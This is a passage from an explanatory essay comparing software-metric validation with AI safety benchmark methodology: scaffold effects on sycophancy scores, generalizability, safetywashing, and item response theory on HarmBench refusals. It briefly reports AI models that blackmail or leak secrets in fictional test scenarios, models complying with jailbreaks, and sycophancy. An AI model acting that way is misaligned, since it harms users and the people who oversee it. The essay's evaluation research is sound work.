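| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

For the three safety tests, the difference is about 5 to 20 points. The scoring method changed along with the format. A program extracted the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while an AI model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes the differences to the whole procedure rather than to the format alone. The models may have behaved differently, or the AI judge may have been more lenient than the answer key.

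The procedure also changed the ranking. With options, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best, at 57.1%, compared with 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Without options, Opus 4.6 was best, at 75.0%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2. A company could truthfully report either model as the less sycophantic one. Newer models have since replaced these February 2026 versions, so the ranking matters less than how easily it changed.

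Gringras's main experiment is much larger, with 60,112 evaluations of six models on four safety benchmarks. It tested scaffolds, which are programs that manage calls to a model so that it can work in several steps. One scaffold, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each part in a separate call, and combine the results in a final call. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe responses by an average of 7.3 percentage points across models and benchmarks. The other two scaffolds lowered it by less than a point.

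On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised the score of Llama 4, a model from Meta, by 18.8 points. The average change across the models with sycophancy data was 0.4 points, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that the scaffold made no difference.

The overall drop occurred partly because map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split up the question. Gringras ran a version that passed the options to every call on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models, but none for Llama 4. Much of the apparent decline in safety therefore came from giving the model a different question, though an operator who used this scaffold would still get the worse answers.

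The scoring code can cause large differences too. In a side experiment, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two commercial scaffolds on factual questions about AI. The code looked for a single capital letter as the answer, and in longer responses it counted the word "I" as that letter. Correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the mistake only by reading the responses, because the summary statistics didn't reveal it.

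### What a reliability of 0.251 means

If scores depend so much on how someone measures them, averaging over many conditions might cancel out the differences. Gringras tested this with a generalizability coefficient, G. It estimates how well an average score would hold up if someone replaced the benchmarks and scaffolds with others of the same kind. The calculation splits the variation in scores into real differences between models and differences that depend on the conditions:

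G = σ²(models) / (σ²(models) + σ²(error))

σ²(models) is the variance of the models' average scores over all the conditions one could have chosen. σ²(error) comes from models doing better on some benchmarks or scaffolds than on others, and it shrinks as the number of conditions grows. If b is the number of benchmarks and s the number of scaffolds,

σ²(error) = σ²(model × benchmark) / b + σ²(model × scaffold) / s + σ²(rest) / (b × s)

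A benchmark that is equally hard for every model doesn't add to the error, because it doesn't change the order of the models. G is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' averages on two separately chosen sets of conditions. If G is 1, the choice of conditions doesn't affect the comparison, and if G is 0, the average doesn't help predict which model would do better under other conditions.

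Gringras obtained G = 0.251 with four benchmarks and four ways of running the models (three scaffolds and none). The estimated σ²(models) was about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Together, these imply an error variance of about 0.0021, or a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so the models' real averages differ by less than the error in measuring them. The error in the gap between two models is larger, about 6.4 points, so a lead of 5 points on this composite score could easily come from the choice of benchmarks.

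More benchmarks would raise G, because most of the error comes from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. Tripling the number of benchmarks cuts that part of the error to a third. If there were no other error, G would rise to about 0.5. Gringras projects 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

All of these figures are very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879. Although the experiment had 60,112 evaluations, the calculation compares models, and only five had complete data. Gringras found the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random from those five, with repeats allowed, so a typical draw contained only three or four different models. Changing the data also moved the estimate of G a long way, to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and to 0.37 in an analysis that included the sixth model.

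Gringras concludes that a single composite score shouldn't decide whether a company releases a model. The interval supports that conclusion only in that nobody has shown the composite to be reliable. The composite could still be reliable, since the interval includes 0.879, which would be very good. A low G would have two possible explanations. The benchmarks might be poor measures of one attribute, or good measures of several attributes that aren't correlated, such as bias and sycophancy. More benchmarks would raise G in either case, but in the second, reporting the attributes separately would be more useful.

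### What a full definition of a score contains

A reader can tell whether two scores are comparable only if the developers state every choice that could change them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell list what a report should say about the scorer, including the AI model and its version, its instructions and examples, the text of any policy it applies, the scale and the cutoff. Chouldechova and colleagues would add a precise account of what counts as bad behaviour and of which requests the prompts are supposed to represent. Gringras adds the answer format and the scaffold. Much of this has a counterpart in software:

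| What to state | Fan-out | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | How many other functions could break this one | How often someone can get usable harmful help |
| Material | Which files, and whether libraries count | Prompt set and version, and how its developers chose the prompts |
| Conditions | Tool, version and settings | Model version, standing instructions, temperature, answer format, scaffold |
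| Counting rule | Distinct functions or every call | Scorer, its instructions and its cutoff |
| Awkward cases | Calls that the tool can't trace | Empty responses and answers that the scorer can't read |
| Aggregation | Average or maximum over functions | Number of tries, and whether one success is enough |
| Checks | Comparison with a count by hand | The scorer's errors for each model and type of harm |

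How an analysis scores awkward cases, such as unreadable answers, can reverse a result. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, one of Gringras's scaffolds lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when the analysis excluded them.

Solanke proposes that every benchmark come with a metric registry that records such choices. Keeping one would take developers little extra work, since they have to make the choices anyway, and they could publish most of it without revealing private prompts. The registry would also help where the law requires companies to evaluate a model but lets them choose the scorer.

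Even when a metric is completely defined, its scores can change once a company withdraws the AI model that does the scoring. If developers keep the responses they have scored, then when they have to replace a scorer, they can run the old and new versions on the same responses, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did with five scorers, and publish both results. Readers would then know how much of a change in the score came from the new scorer and how much from the model being tested. For comparisons between models, Wan and colleagues similarly recommend reporting results under more than one scorer and checking whether the conclusion holds.

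## Code size and model capability as confounders

Even a metric that everyone computes in the same way can predict faults merely because it tracks code size. A class with 1,000 lines gives programmers more chances to make a mistake than a class with 50, and it usually has more methods, conditions and links to other classes. A count of any of these will be high in the classes where testers find many faults, even if none of them causes faults. Class size is then a confounder, a third variable that influences both the metric and the outcome and so creates or inflates their association. For AI safety scores, the most likely confounder is the model's general capability.

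### Taking size out of a correlation

El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, illustrate the problem with invented figures for 220 classes:

| Classes | Coupling | Faulty | Not faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | High | 91 | 19 | 83% |
| All | Low | 19 | 91 | 17% |
| Large | High | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Large | Low | 10 | 1 | 91% |
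| Small | High | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Small | Low | 9 | 90 | 9% |

Coupling makes no difference to the odds of a fault among large classes or among small ones. Across all classes, the odds are about 23 times as high for highly coupled classes, but only because 99 of those 110 classes are large, and large classes are more likely to have faults.

Real metrics take many values, so analysts usually adjust for size with a formula instead of splitting the classes into two groups. The partial correlation between a metric *m* and faults *f*, controlling for size *s*, is

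r(mf, controlling for s) = (r_mf − r_ms × r_fs) / √((1 − r_ms²)(1 − r_fs²))

Suppose that the metric correlates at 0.5 with faults and 0.8 with size, and that faults correlate at 0.6 with size. Then

(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.36)) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04

The metric correlates at 0.8 with size, and size correlates at 0.6 with faults, so we would expect a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between the metric and faults if size were the only link between them. The observed correlation is 0.5, which leaves a partial correlation of only about 0.04 after controlling for size. If the metric correlated at only 0.3 with size, the partial correlation would be 0.42.

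The result is fragile when the metric and size are strongly correlated. In the worked example, a raw correlation of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would raise the partial correlation from 0.04 to 0.25. Sampling error can easily produce a difference of 0.1 in a study of a hundred classes.

### Field faults in a telecommunications framework

El Emam and colleagues then tested for this effect in 174 C++ classes from a telecommunications framework written by 14 programmers. The developers had traced failures reported by users to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. These faults came to light in actual use, unlike those in Basili and colleagues' study. El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001) later published the study as a journal article under the same title.

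The researchers fitted two logistic regressions for each metric, one with the metric alone and one with lines of code as a second predictor. The table gives the factor by which the odds of a fault change when the metric rises by one standard deviation. A factor of 1 means no association.

| Metric | Correlation with size | Odds factor, metric alone | Odds factor, size controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
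| Methods added by a subclass | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Response for a class | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods weighted by complexity | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Coupling between objects | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of cohesion (LCOM) | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

Before controlling for size, the first four metrics were significantly associated with faults, as expected from earlier studies, and LCOM's association was borderline. After controlling for size, none of the five was significantly associated with faults, but size itself was, with odds factors between 1.9 and 2.8. Depth of inheritance had no association with faults even before the adjustment, perhaps because the framework made little use of inheritance.

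The study shows that a correlation with faults, which Basili and colleagues and others had relied on, isn't enough to establish that a metric measures anything beyond size. It is much weaker evidence that the metrics have no effect of their own. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for coupling's odds factor after adjusting for size is roughly 0.7 to 1.5, which still includes the original 1.39. Response for a class has a correlation of 0.88 with size, which leaves less than a quarter of its variation for estimating a separate effect.

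El Emam and colleagues also considered the question open. When they reanalysed another team's data on 32 classes, several design metrics, such as the number of states a class can be in, remained associated with faults after they controlled for size. *A Validation of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 1999) tested 24 metrics on a second C++ system, with 85 classes. Four were still associated with field faults after the adjustment for size. Two of those four, both measures of coupling, were useful for prediction, including coupling between objects, which had failed on the first system.

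### When controlling for size hides a real effect

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected to adjusting for class size. A confounder has to come causally before the metric it distorts. Engineers can't measure a class's size any earlier than many of the design metrics, so in Evanco's view size isn't a confounder. He also argued that adding size to a model of defects can make the model internally inconsistent.

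The argument about timing isn't convincing as it stands, because a cause can act before anyone can measure it. A designer can read a class's coupling from a diagram before anyone has written a line of code, but the amount of work that the class has to do was probably settled before the diagram. The final line count is then a late sign of an early cause. Still, Evanco was right that the direction of causation matters. Two diagrams show why:

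```
Confounding:   coupling  <---  size  --->  faults

Mediation:     coupling  --->  size  --->  faults
```

Suppose a bank wants its Account class to handle loans and foreign currencies as well. The class grows, and because it does more, it depends on more classes (higher coupling) and contains more faults. Size therefore confounds the association between coupling and faults. A programmer who reduced the coupling without reducing the work would not prevent any faults, and controlling for size correctly removes the association.

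Now suppose Account has the same job as before, but a programmer splits the rules on limits among five other classes. Account needs extra lines to call each class, convert the data and handle errors, and some of those lines are wrong. Coupling now causes faults by increasing size, so size is a mediator. Controlling for size would again remove the association, but this time it would hide a real effect, since undoing the split would prevent faults.

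The partial correlation can't distinguish between the two cases. If the relationships are linear and there are no other links, the metric's correlation with faults equals r_ms × r_fs in both diagrams, so the numerator of the formula is zero. Telling the cases apart requires other evidence, such as an experiment in which some programmers reduce coupling and others don't. Coupling may also both lengthen the code and make it harder to understand, in which case controlling for size leaves only the second effect.

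Adjusting for code size can also change what a metric means. If two classes have the same number of lines, the one with more methods has shorter methods on average. A regression that includes both line count and method count therefore compares many short methods with a few long ones. A programmer deciding whether to add a method is making a different comparison.

For a manager who only wants to know where to test, the direction of causation doesn't matter much. Line counts are easy to collect, so the manager needs to know whether a metric adds information beyond line count. Controlling for size shows this under either causal diagram.

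Later studies used better statistics but didn't settle the direction. *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2014 study in which Zhou and colleagues examined six open-source systems and again found that size accounted for associations between metrics and faults. Zhou's team, like El Emam, recommended always controlling for size. Tahir's team objected that the 2014 test assumes a normal distribution, which such effects often don't have. They instead estimated the effect that runs through size and recomputed it on many random resamples of the data.

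Across 23 systems and seven metrics, Tahir and colleagues found a consistent effect through size only for coupling between objects. For the other metrics, the effect was significant in only some systems. Some of that inconsistency may reflect differences in how many classes and faults each system had. The researchers also treat "confounding" and "mediation" as names for the same effect, so their results don't show whether size is a confounder or a mediator. They recommend testing for the effect of size in one's own data and controlling for it if it is strong, which is sensible for prediction but not sufficient for deciding what code to rewrite.

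They also tested for moderation, where the strength of the link between a metric and faults depends on class size. Fan-out showed the clearest signs of it. An earlier analysis, *Revisiting the size effect in software fault prediction models* (2021), found moderation for every metric tested on one version of the search library Lucene, with a stronger effect in larger classes. When moderation is present, a single adjusted figure is an average that may not describe either small or large classes.

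### Metrics that have to beat code size

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, propose that a complexity metric for these applications should count as valid only if it still predicts maintenance problems after controlling for lines of code. The programs they study send prompts to a language model and act on its answers. A prompt may contain rules such as "if the input is ambiguous, ask for clarification", which affect the program's behaviour but don't count towards cyclomatic complexity.

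They tested 52 candidate metrics, 11 of them traditional, on 118 components from 18 open-source projects. The three outcomes came from the projects' histories: how many parts of a component needed repeated bug fixes, in how many months people changed it, and how many people contributed to it. To pass, a metric needed a significant partial correlation with all three outcomes, and ten metrics did.

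| Metric | Average correlation | With size controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Stored variables with names such as "memory" or "history" | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Places where the code calls the language model | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Response for a class | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Share of prompt instructions that contain a condition | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Cyclomatic complexity fell furthest because it correlated at 0.87 with lines of code. Xu and colleagues conclude that metrics should count distinct things, such as separate calls to the model, rather than volume. Their prompt metrics remained significant when they also adjusted for one of the strongest code metrics, which suggests that complicated prompts cause work of their own.

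Age may be a confounder as well as size. An older component has had more time to change and attract contributors, and it may also have accumulated more stored variables and more calls to the model. Xu and colleagues controlled for size but not for age.

The results on new projects also provide only limited support for the metrics. Xu and colleagues tried them on 20 components from six other projects, and the count of memory variables again had a partial correlation of 0.40, below the level of about 0.46 needed for statistical significance in a sample that size. The count of calls to the model, second best in the main sample, isn't among the four new metrics they list as still positively associated with maintenance problems. They explain that newer programming frameworks hide such calls behind other functions. That is plausible, but it means the metric may already need a new definition.

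### Safety benchmarks and general capability

General capability can confound AI safety scores, much as code size confounds software metrics. A safety benchmark adds little if it ranks models in the same order as general tests do. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

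They first took 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and collected the scores of 26 chat models. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most between models:

capability score = w₁ × benchmark 1 + w₂ × benchmark 2 + … + w₁₂ × benchmark 12

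This one number accounted for about 71% of the variance in the 12 sets of scores. Finally, they adjusted the safety benchmark scores so that higher always meant safer, and computed the correlation between each benchmark's ranking of the models and the ranking by capability.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
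| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as rated by AI models | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoidance of stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to harmful requests | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text-based games that reward ruthlessness | −0.50 |
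| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Absence of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.40 low. They found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Benchmarks near that cutoff are hard to classify, because with 26 models a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.64. But the gap between TruthfulQA and sycophancy is far too wide to be noise.

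The benchmarks' names were a poor guide to how their scores correlated with capability. ANLI, a set of questions written to fool older language models, and the jailbreak benchmarks both test resistance to deliberately difficult input, yet ANLI had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while the jailbreak benchmarks had a negative one. For BBQ, the bias test used in Anthropic's system cards, the correlation was −0.37 on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that the text doesn't say, and 0.77 on questions that the text does answer. BBQ's developers had included the answerable questions only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind had reported results on them as a safety metric.

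In one case the mathematics shows exactly how capability gets into a score. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says that it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the answer was right, 0 if not). Lower is better. The score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

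Here "accuracy" is the share of right answers at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model always says 60% and is right 60% of the time, and another always says 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the calibration part of the Brier score is 0 for each. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, only because the second model is right more often. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while a metric based only on the calibration part correlated at 0.20. The Brier score works well for comparing two ways of calibrating one model, but it's a poor choice for comparing the calibration of different models.

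### Results on newer models

The models in that study are now very old, but capability still behaves much like a single quantity in newer ones. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that one component accounts for 79% of the variance in frontier models' benchmark scores. Whether safety scores still correlate with capability depends on the kind of benchmark.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* is the most direct follow-up and covers 53 models. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Refusal and over-refusal were largely unrelated to capability and had a strong negative correlation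 with each other.

BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A model that gives an answer the text doesn't support may be relying on a stereotype or reasoning badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. This score is often the only bias result in the reports that accompany commercial models.

Benchmarks that test what a model does are mostly less correlated with capability than benchmarks that test what it knows. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take unsafe actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and capability. It measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had used an earlier version of the same leaderboard as a measure of alignment and found that it tracked capability.

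*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about applying human rights to people's actual lives, covers some of the most recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on harm, where a higher score is better. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score of the 15 models, but its harm score was barely above that of Kimi K2.6, which scored more than a point lower on capability. The capability score comes from the benchmark's own tasks, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Ren's.

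These correlations can change a lot when researchers add models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. Across the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labelled harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge, but across 20 models the correlation was only 0.16. Another test gave models the chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets in a fictional scenario. Among the first 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). With 40 models the correlation weakened to −0.16, though neither the original correlation nor its weakening is firmly established.

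### Nothing new and nothing real

The parallel with code size is incomplete because Ren and colleagues had no outcome data. El Emam and colleagues had data on field faults, and they showed that metrics stopped predicting the faults once size was in the model. Ren and colleagues measured only how closely safety scores follow capability, which corresponds to finding that coupling correlates at 0.46 with class size. Such a correlation is a good reason to be suspicious of a metric, but it doesn't show that the metric is unrelated to harm.

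Capability may itself make a model safer. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and they aren't. A model that knows more pharmacology is more likely to warn the user. A benchmark of such questions would correlate strongly with capability because knowledge prevents injuries. Controlling for capability would hide this benefit, just as controlling for size hides the harm from coupling in the mediation diagram.

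Whether the correlation is a defect therefore depends on the claim. A hospital that wants the model with the fewest dangerous answers can use the benchmark as it is. But a company can't use it that way to show that its new safety training worked, because the score might have risen just as much if the company had only trained a larger model. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with claims like the company's, and they are right about those.

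Whether a score adds information beyond capability is a separate question from whether it reflects the attribute it is named for. TruthfulQA may well measure something real, since repeating fewer falsehoods is an improvement, while adding little to a ranking by capability. The R-Judge figure for harmless records is nearly unrelated to general knowledge, but a model that called every record harmless would get a perfect score.

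This makes it risky for developers to follow Ren and colleagues' advice to design safety benchmarks that don't correlate with capability. The easiest way to lower the correlation is to add noise. Another way is to drop the questions on which capable models really are safer. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation isn't evidence of a benchmark's quality, but a developer who aims for a low correlation may still end up with a worse test. Their other main recommendation, to publish each benchmark's correlation with capability, doesn't have this problem.

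The sign of the correlation matters too. Capability predicts the WMDP biology score (−0.88) at least as well as it predicts the ETHICS score (0.82). Ren and colleagues still consider WMDP safe from misuse, because a company can't improve its score by making the model more capable. A score can also be necessary even if capability fully predicts it, because a government deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon. A rank correlation gives only the order of the models, not how dangerous any of them is.

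A fairer test would check whether a safety score predicts a separate outcome once capability is held constant, as El Emam's did for code size. Wang and colleagues tried this, using an average of two knowledge tests to control for capability. AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had a partial correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks in a different test. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result is evidence that the two tests agree, not that either predicts real-world harm. The control is also weaker than a line count because it leaves out skill at planning and using tools, so some of the remaining correlation may still reflect capability.

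Wang and colleagues also compared developers. After they adjusted for knowledge, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and for more than half on resisting jailbreaks. Each developer contributed only a few models, and the study can't show what caused the differences. But if models with similar knowledge can differ this much, safety benchmarks have something besides capability to measure.

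## Whether a set of metrics measures the attributes it names

A metric that still predicts faults after an analyst controls for code size probably measures something besides size, but that may not be the attribute the metric is named after. Psychologists face the same problem when they measure intelligence or anxiety, and they address it by examining the correlations among many measurements. An analyst can do the same with software metrics, without any fault reports.

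### From a table of scores to a few factors

Take a table with one row for each class and one column for each metric. Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, produce most of the correlation between the columns. With a single factor, and with every metric rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the value of metric *j* for class *i* is

x_ij = λ_j × F_i + e_ij

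F_i is the class's position on the factor. The loading λ_j is how closely the metric follows the factor, and e_ij is everything else that affects the metric. If these other influences are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two metrics is the product of their loadings. The analyst chooses the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two size metrics correlate at 0.72, two cohesion metrics correlate at 0.63, and every correlation between the groups is about 0.1. A single factor cannot produce this pattern, because all four metrics would need high loadings to produce the first two correlations, and the correlations between the groups would then average well over 0.6. Two weakly correlated factors can produce it if the size metrics load at 0.9 and 0.8 on one factor (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) and the cohesion metrics load at 0.9 and 0.7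 on the other.

The square of a loading is the share of a metric's variation that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.9 means 81% and a loading of 0.5 only 25%. A metric's communality is the share that all the factors together account for.

An analyst has to name each factor by looking at which metrics load on it and deciding what they have in common. An exploratory analysis lets any metric load on any factor. In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which metrics belong to which factor and tests that arrangement, ideally on new data.

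### Sixty-three software metrics

Arif and colleagues ran three tools (Designite, JHawk and Understand) on Apache Maven and obtained 96 metrics. They set aside 33, including cyclomatic complexity, which the tools compute for each method and then add up. The remaining 63 included 35 metrics of size, 11 of inheritance, 11 of coupling and 6 of cohesion.

Nine of the 63 metrics were left out because they nearly duplicated others, and factor analysis breaks down when two columns are almost the same. For the remaining 54, the common rules for choosing the number of factors gave answers from 2 to 22. The researchers had expected five factors, started with eight and settled on six, which they found easier to label. The six are size, cohesion, in-coupling (how much other classes use the class), out-coupling (how much the class uses others), subclasses and ancestors.

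They then dropped the metrics that didn't fit and tested the remaining 34 on 22 other open-source Java projects.

| Result | Metrics | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded well on the expected factor | 24 | Maven and 22 other projects |
| Loaded as expected on Maven, but weakly elsewhere | 10 | Maven and 22 other projects |
| Followed none of the factors closely | 10 | Maven only |
| Loaded on the wrong factor | 10 | Maven only |
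| Too close to another metric to analyse | 9 | Maven only |
| Total | 63 | |

Many of the 24 successful metrics are similar to each other. Eleven count lines or statements. Only two are cohesion metrics, and both are versions of LCOM from the same tool, Understand. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that such similar metrics can create an illusion of agreement, since they would correlate even if neither had much to do with cohesion.

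The failures are also less certain. The 20 metrics that followed no factor or the wrong one were tested only on Maven. Some of the weak results also look like problems with a tool. Designite's line count loaded on size at 0.99 for Maven but at only 0.39 for the other projects, where the other two tools' line counts loaded at 0.95 and 0.99. A line count can hardly fail to measure size, so the most likely explanation is an error in counting the lines or merging the tools' results. Designite's depth of inheritance also correlated at only about 0.3 with the other two tools' values. The number of methods, however, loaded at 0.36 whether Designite or Understand computed it, which suggests that it does vary separately from length.

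A confirmatory analysis normally comes with fit indices, which measure how well the whole model reproduces the observed correlations. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ones. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the variables are unrelated, and should exceed 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, and should be below 0.06.

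Arif and colleagues left out indices of overall fit, saying they were testing individual metrics, not looking for the best overall model. But a loading on "cohesion" means little if the six-factor arrangement is wrong, and readers can't judge that without the indices. Two loadings slightly above 1 give some reason for concern, since they would mean that the factor explains more than all of the metric's variation. The researchers attribute this to near-duplicate metrics, which could easily make the overall fit poor too.

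### Metrics that passed in 2019 and failed in 2026

Nilson and colleagues accepted 12 metrics, including LCOM2 and response for a class, and said that the tool Understand offers response for a class. In the study by Arif and colleagues, Understand's response for a class had too low a communality to keep, and JHawk's LCOM2 loaded on size.

Nilson and colleagues required a metric to correlate with faults or maintainability, while Arif and colleagues required it to group with other metrics of the same attribute. A metric that mainly measures size can pass the first test, because large classes have more faults, and fail the second. LCOM2 is a plausible example. It compares pairs of methods, and a class with *n* methods has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for 10 methods and 190 for 20. When most pairs share no variable, the score grows roughly with the square of the number of methods, so a high score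 is poor evidence that a class lacks cohesion.

The failure of the response-for-a-class metric is harder to interpret. Arif and colleagues measured it with the tool Understand, which doesn't follow Chidamber and Kemerer's definition, so they tested a different metric under the same name.

Coupling between objects passed in both tools, but it mostly measured a different attribute in each. JHawk's version loaded on in-coupling (0.85) and Understand's on out-coupling (0.78). A high value from JHawk therefore mostly means that many other classes depend on the class, so changing it is risky, while a high value from Understand mostly means that the class depends on many others and may break when they change. Basili and colleagues linked faults to the number of classes that a class uses, so a team can't assume that their result holds for JHawk's figure.

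### Item response theory

The usual score on an AI benchmark is already an average over hundreds of prompts, and those prompts may not all measure the same thing. To find out, an analyst can use a table with one row for each AI model and one column for each prompt, or item, with a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a failure. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, estimates the probability of each pass. In the two-parameter logistic model, it is

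P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the AI model's ability, which on a safety benchmark might be its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The item's difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination *a* is how sharply that chance rises with ability near that point.

For a model with θ = 1 and an item with a = 2 and b = 0, the exponent is −2 × (1 − 0) = −2, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88. The table adds a weaker model and two other items:

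| Item | a | b | Chance for θ = 0 | Chance for θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item above | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| A harder item | 2 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| An item that discriminates poorly | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The stronger model has the better chance on every item with positive discrimination, which makes the theory testable. Suppose one AI model reliably does better on requests about weapons and another on requests to copy song lyrics. A single θ for each model cannot reproduce that pattern, however difficult the items are, so the analyst has to give each model two abilities. The term a(θ − b) then becomes a sum of such terms, one for each ability.

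### When nearly every model passes

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether a single tendency to refuse dangerous requests explains the scores in HELM Safety, a suite from Stanford University. The suite consists of five datasets, and its headline score is the plain average of the scores on them (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, *HELM Safety*, 2024).

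Four of the five datasets could measure refusal: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, a collection of attacks from Anthropic, and the unsafe prompts in *XSTest*. But the 81 AI models in the suite passed an average of 92% to 94% of items on each of these except HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues concluded that those three datasets were saturated and analysed only HarmBench, where the average was 67%.

Item response theory shows how much information a saturated test loses. An item gives a² × P × (1 − P) information about a model's ability, where P is the model's chance of passing the item and a is the item's discrimination. At a 50% chance of passing, that is 0.25a², and at 98% it is about 0.02a². A test made of the easier items therefore needs about 13 times as many items to locate the model equally well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the same formula to shorten benchmarks, choosing each new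 item to suit the model's estimated ability. About ten items were enough to rank models on HarmBench almost as the full test does. A short test made this way also has any flaws that the full test has.

Researchers don't agree on when a test is saturated. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* calls a test saturated when the gap between the best and median models is below 0.05 on a rescaled score, which was true of four of its 56 benchmarks. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, an entry in a database of benchmark responses, lists HarmBench as saturated without defining the term. HarmBench can reasonably be called saturated or unsaturated. The best model in HELM Safety's first release already scored 0.98 on it, so it does little to show which leading model is safest, but it still separates weaker models from stronger ones. The comparison omits the newest models because HELM stopped adding evaluations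 in June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

A saturated test can still be worth running. SimpleSafetyTests consists of blunt requests, such as how to make a bomb, and Kaiyom and colleagues included it as a lower bound. They found that GPT-4 Turbo and one of Meta's Llama models refused every request except one for an email persuading strangers to send money. Such a failure matters even if every other model passes, but the test doesn't help choose between two models that both pass.

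### One score for three kinds of request

HELM's version of HarmBench has 400 items, and Stewart and colleagues could use 398 of them. Of these, 199 are direct requests, 99 are requests within a longer scenario, and 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two AI judges rated each response, and the researchers counted it as a pass only if both gave it the top rating.

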